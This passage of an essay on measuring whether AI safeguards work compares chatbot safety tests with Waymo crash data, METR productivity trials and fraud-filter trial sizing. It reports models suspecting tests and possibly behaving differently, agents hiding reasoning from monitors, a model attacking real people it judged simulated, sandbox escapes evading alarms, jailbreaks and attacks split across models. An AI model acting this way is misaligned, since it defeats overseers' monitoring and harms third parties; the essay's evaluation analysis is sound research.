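| Refusal of a benign request on a sensitive subject | 0% | 0.3% |
| Harmless answer to a single risky message about suicide or self-harm | 99.3% | 100% |
| Appropriate behavior throughout a longer conversation about suicide or self-harm | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

The last row compares the same model with and without written safety instructions, which made a large difference. But another Claude model played every user, working from descriptions by Anthropic's policy experts, so the test could not show whether a person in crisis would have been safer afterwards. The margins of error suggest that the test was small, with about 50 conversations.

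A validation study of a court tool at least compares the tool's scores with events in people's lives. These tests compare a model's answers with a grader's rubric, which is a step further from the outcome. The rubric can even penalize answers that reduce harm. In one scenario, the model declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic, which grades strictly to see more kinds of failure, flagged many such answers even though they discouraged drug use. If this advice prevents infections among people who will inject anyway, a model that scores better by withholding it could do more harm.

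Anthropic sometimes uses evidence about outcomes. For example, its model less often suggests substitutes for self-harm, such as holding ice cubes, and Anthropic counts this as an improvement because research has not shown that these substitutes meaningfully reduce self-harm. It also calls one test of online influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated, and the same caution applies to tests that simulate users in crisis.

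The same complaint applies to other developers' tests. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on an OpenAI system card, Zvi objects that the company's mental health tests measure only whether an answer broke its policy, when the important question is whether the answer helped or harmed the user. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a review which found that many tests of harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability. A developer could then report better safety scores each year just because its models were becoming more capable.

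### When a model suspects a test

An AI model may recognize a test while taking it, whereas a defendant whose old records help validate a court tool doesn't behave differently because of the study. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

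The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. If it did behave better for that reason, test results could greatly understate how often it misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of tasks when it thinks it is being tested and in 10% when it thinks the task is real. If it thinks it is being tested in 96% of evaluation tasks, evaluators will see a rate of about 1.4%. If it thinks so in only 20% of real users' tasks, the rate in those tasks will be 8.2%, about six times as high.

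Doing this calculation for a real model requires knowing how much the belief changes the model's behavior. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about the size or direction of the change in behavior. Developers can study this by telling a model in some runs but not others that someone is watching. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told about a monitor, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

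A model can also mistake real targets for simulated ones. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to take bad behavior in a test seriously even if the model seems to know it is being tested.

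Tests also cover less time than real use. Anthropic reviewed an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before its staff began using it widely as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behavior appeared only afterwards, in monitored use inside the company. Monitoring can also count incidents among a known number of real tasks, which a test can't do. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. That figure is useful evidence, although it includes only the cases that the monitoring caught.

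### Counting injuries per mile

Robotaxis have much better outcome data. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in five US metropolitan areas, publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same places. Its figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
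| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected at the rate of human drivers. The comparison was not randomized, but it uses the company's mileage records, crash reports required by federal rules, and a human baseline from police records. Outside researchers can download the data and repeat the analysis.

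Waymo raised the human baseline rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. The comparison adjusts for where in each city the cars drive but not for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. It also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

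Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk ones and people in old cars without modern safety features. That is the right baseline for measuring the effect on today's roads, but sober drivers in new cars would be a stricter one. A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, suggests that the age of the cars matters little. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human drivers and 90% lower than those for drivers of recent models.

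These problems are far too small to explain the result, because the human injury rate would have to be overstated more than fivefold to erase the difference. But the 16% fall in deaths at Kaiser's hospitals was small enough that an unmeasured change in care could account for much of it. An evaluation without randomization is most convincing when the effect is far larger than any plausible bias.

A chatbot company would find it hard to copy this method. It can count conversations, but most carry no risk of serious harm, and no federal agency gets a report when a user hurts himself the next day. The right human baseline is also unclear, because a person in crisis who had no chatbot might have called a friend, searched the web or done nothing.

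### Programmers who misjudged a tool

A trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives a reason to distrust users' reports of whether a safeguard helped them, even though such reports would be cheaper to collect than outcome data. In early 2025, METR let experienced programmers choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. There were 246 tasks, according to Domenic, a programmer who took part. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a range from 2% to 39% longer. Yet the programmers believed that AI was speeding them up, as Bowley (2026) notes in *METR’s developer productivity research*. Moon (2026), in *The AI Productivity Paradox*, puts the perceived time saving at 20%.

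This study was about productivity, and people may judge their own safety better or worse than their speed. But the programmers had years of experience and could track their time, while someone who talked to a chatbot during a crisis can't know what would have happened without it.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial (range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the newcomers (range 15% less to 9% more).

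METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks the real gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has 20 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for ten of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If the programmer holds back five of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to 17%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to give up their tools.

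As with risk scores, the remedy is to run the trial before the safeguard becomes routine. In a safeguard trial, though, people are more likely to avoid the group that has the safeguard. Users who dislike a filter can switch to another service, and if the company then compares only those who stay, the filter will seem more effective than it was.

### A trial of a misuse safeguard

Suppose a company has a new filter meant to stop people from using its model for fraud. It turns the filter on for a random half of accounts and counts how many accounts in each half cause harm over the next month. Without the filter, 1 account in 10,000 would cause harm, and the filter halves that rate.

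The sample-size formula for court trials works here too, but a halving is a large change relative to such a small rate, so p should be the average of the two groups' rates, 0.75 in 10,000. The difference, d, is 0.5 in 10,000:

15.7 × 0.000075 / 0.00005² ≈ 470,000 accounts per group

| Accounts causing harm each month without the filter | Accounts per group needed to detect a halving |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 |
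| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 4.7 billion |

A large AI company could manage the first two rows easily and perhaps the third. In the last row, the two groups together would need more accounts than there are people on Earth. A company with a billion accounts could instead run the trial for more than nine months, if it could find every case. A weaker filter that prevented only a tenth of the harm would also need a much larger trial, with about 15 million accounts in each group at the 1-in-10,000 rate.

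Finding the cases is the harder part. The company would need to count frauds from an independent source, such as victims' complaints or reports from banks, rather than from the filter's own alerts, because blocking a request doesn't necessarily prevent a fraud. If these sources revealed only a fifth of the frauds, the trial would need five times as many accounts, about 2.4 million per group.

In every row of the table, the comparison group has about 47 harmful accounts and the other group about 24. If the filter works, the company would be allowing about 24 frauds it could have prevented. That may be acceptable for small frauds when nobody knows whether the filter works, but it is much harder to accept for suicides. A company could reduce this harm by testing a new crisis safeguard against its current one, so that no group goes without protection. It could also introduce the safeguard to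 groups of users in random order, or compare users on either side of a risk cutoff.

### Refusals and harm that moves elsewhere

The trial also has to measure how much the safeguard hinders people who meant no harm. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed queries on some risky subjects to a less capable model. These safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and the company acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

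If the fraud filter interrupted 5% of accounts, it would interrupt 500 of every 10,000 and prevent half a fraud, or 1,000 interruptions for each fraud prevented. That might be acceptable if each interruption took a user ten seconds. It would not be worthwhile if many of those users were security staff who couldn't repair their own systems. A company that tracks only one number still has to make this trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often.

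Someone whose request is refused may also go elsewhere. Suppose each group in the trial has a million accounts, and 100 people in each would commit fraud without the filter. The filter stops 50 in its group. Ten of them give up, 30 use another company's model, and ten open new accounts that happen to be assigned to the comparison group. The company counts 50 frauds with the filter and 110 without it. It reports a 55% reduction, although the filter prevented only ten of the 100 frauds.

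Testers hired to attack Fable 5.1 showed how people can combine services. In ten sessions, they asked it for harmless-looking pieces of a cyberattack without revealing the target. Four sessions produced a working attack, but only with help from a second, less capable model. In three of those four, the second model assembled the attack from general, defensive or educational material that Fable 5.1 had supplied. Anthropic expects that weaker models could get comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 would have prevented little by refusing every request.

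To detect displacement, a company needs outcome data from outside its own service, just as the Colorado trial used statewide hospital records. It could switch a filter on in randomly chosen regions and compare the total number of frauds that victims there report to the police with the total in the other regions. There are far fewer regions than accounts, though, and a person in one region can defraud someone in another.

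### What no incidents can prove

For the worst harms, the evidence is often that nothing has happened yet. Statisticians use the rule of three to judge such evidence. If n independent trials pass without an event, the results are still compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n. When an event has a chance p of happening in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

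The testing firm 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts to Fable 5.1 and got nothing it could turn into a cyberweapon. By the rule of three, the success rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,200. At that rate, a million similar prompts would succeed about 450 times. That limit applies only to prompts like the ones the firm tried, and a real attacker would look for a different kind.

The rule also explains why Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately. Even if its cars had been in no fatal crashes in 271 million miles, their true rate could be as high as one fatal crash per 90 million miles. If human drivers have about one per 100 million miles, a perfect record would not show that the cars were safer.

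A few successes can be dangerously reassuring. Casper and colleagues mention that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth, and that this record led engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of more than one in four.

### Whether to wait for evidence

In political debates, a developer can cite the same lack of data to argue that its models haven't been shown to be dangerous, and a critic can cite it to argue that the developer's safeguards haven't been shown to work. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science." Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written that there was little scientific evidence of AI causing mass casualties.

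The members may have been right about the evidence, but it gives little reassurance. By the rule of three, three years of use without a mass-casualty event would be compatible with a rate of one a year. The actual rate may be far lower, but the absence of disasters isn't enough to show that it is.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should rest on scientific evidence and help produce it. They suggest that when experts disagree about a category of risk, policymakers should seek ways to get evidence faster. In a 2024 article, many of the same people argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The history of risk tools gives this position some support. Courts adopted the tools for plausible reasons, and Dane County kept its tool after a trial found no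 benefit. An AI safety rule could likewise become permanent without protecting anyone.

In their reply to the 2024 article, Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that demanding too much of it before acting makes it harder to collect, because companies control much of the information and decide what to release. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, so a government that acts only on existing evidence will neglect the harms that are hard to measure. Casper and colleagues compare current calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's in the 1960s, and point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not list.

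Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. The two sides also agree on more than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that help people identify and study AI risks, and the 2025 article also calls for policy that generates evidence. They still disagree about burdensome restrictions meant to address risks that nobody has yet observed.

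Risk tools show why rules that produce evidence should come early. Once a company has given a safeguard to everyone, nobody can recreate a comparison group. A government could require AI companies to record serious incidents, save old versions of their safeguards, and randomize the order of a rollout where that is safe. None of this requires knowing in advance how dangerous the models are. Few companies are likely to do all of it voluntarily, because they have the same reasons as other vendors to avoid a test that might make a product look bad.

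A burdensome restriction needs a different argument, based on what happens if the government is wrong. The government can repeal a restriction that proves useless, though the affected businesses and users will have lost something in the meantime, but no later rule can undo an epidemic that a model helped someone cause. This doesn't justify every restriction, because almost any technology could conceivably cause a disaster, but it does mean that the government can't make a trial a condition for acting.

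### Catastrophes and attackers

Most of the lessons from courts and hospitals apply directly to common harms such as fraud, bad medical advice or self-harm. The lesson about who responds to an alert may matter most. AI companies increasingly use one model to monitor another and alert a human reviewer, who is then in much the same position as a nurse receiving a sepsis alert. A company can test the whole process, from detection to response, by planting harmless imitations of dangerous behavior at random times and counting how many its staff stop before the imitations run to completion.

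Monitors need frequent testing, because one that worked well on last year's model may miss much more of what this year's model does. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain an AI agent), 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, according to 凤凰网. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off and a monitor that could see only the model's actions, so these results don't apply to ordinary use.

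Outcome trials do not work for catastrophes, even with more accounts, because researchers need to observe about 70 events to detect a halving of the rate with the usual reliability, and no one would let 70 epidemics happen to test a filter. Developers instead have to build their case from a series of claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this for harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Its claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that other protections would probably contain many of the harms.

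Researchers can test some of these claims separately, but combining them is risky. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and a monitor misses 1% of dangerous conversations. If the failures are independent, both miss 1 in 10,000. If the same disguise fools both, they may both miss as many as 1 in 100. A developer should therefore test the protections together, against the same attacks, before multiplying their failure rates. A model's suspicion that it is being tested could also make it look safe in several tests at once. Anthropic lists this suspicion among the report's limitations.

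Attackers cause a different problem because they adapt to the safeguard. If a trial applies a new fraud filter to half of accounts, a fraudster who encounters it can open more accounts until one lacks it. Once every account has the filter, fraudsters have more reason to put in the work of finding a way around it. The trial might therefore show a large effect that disappears a few months after full adoption.

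Researchers can instead measure how much effort an attack takes. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) announced that the time the institute's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The experts could still bypass the safety rules of every system they tested.

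The time an expert needs to bypass a safeguard is a surrogate measure of the harm it prevents. A safeguard that takes an expert hours to bypass will stop many casual misusers, but the measure can mislead, because if one person publishes a method, everyone else needs only the time it takes to copy it. A developer would have to repeat the measurement whenever someone published a new bypass, and record how long the previous one kept working.
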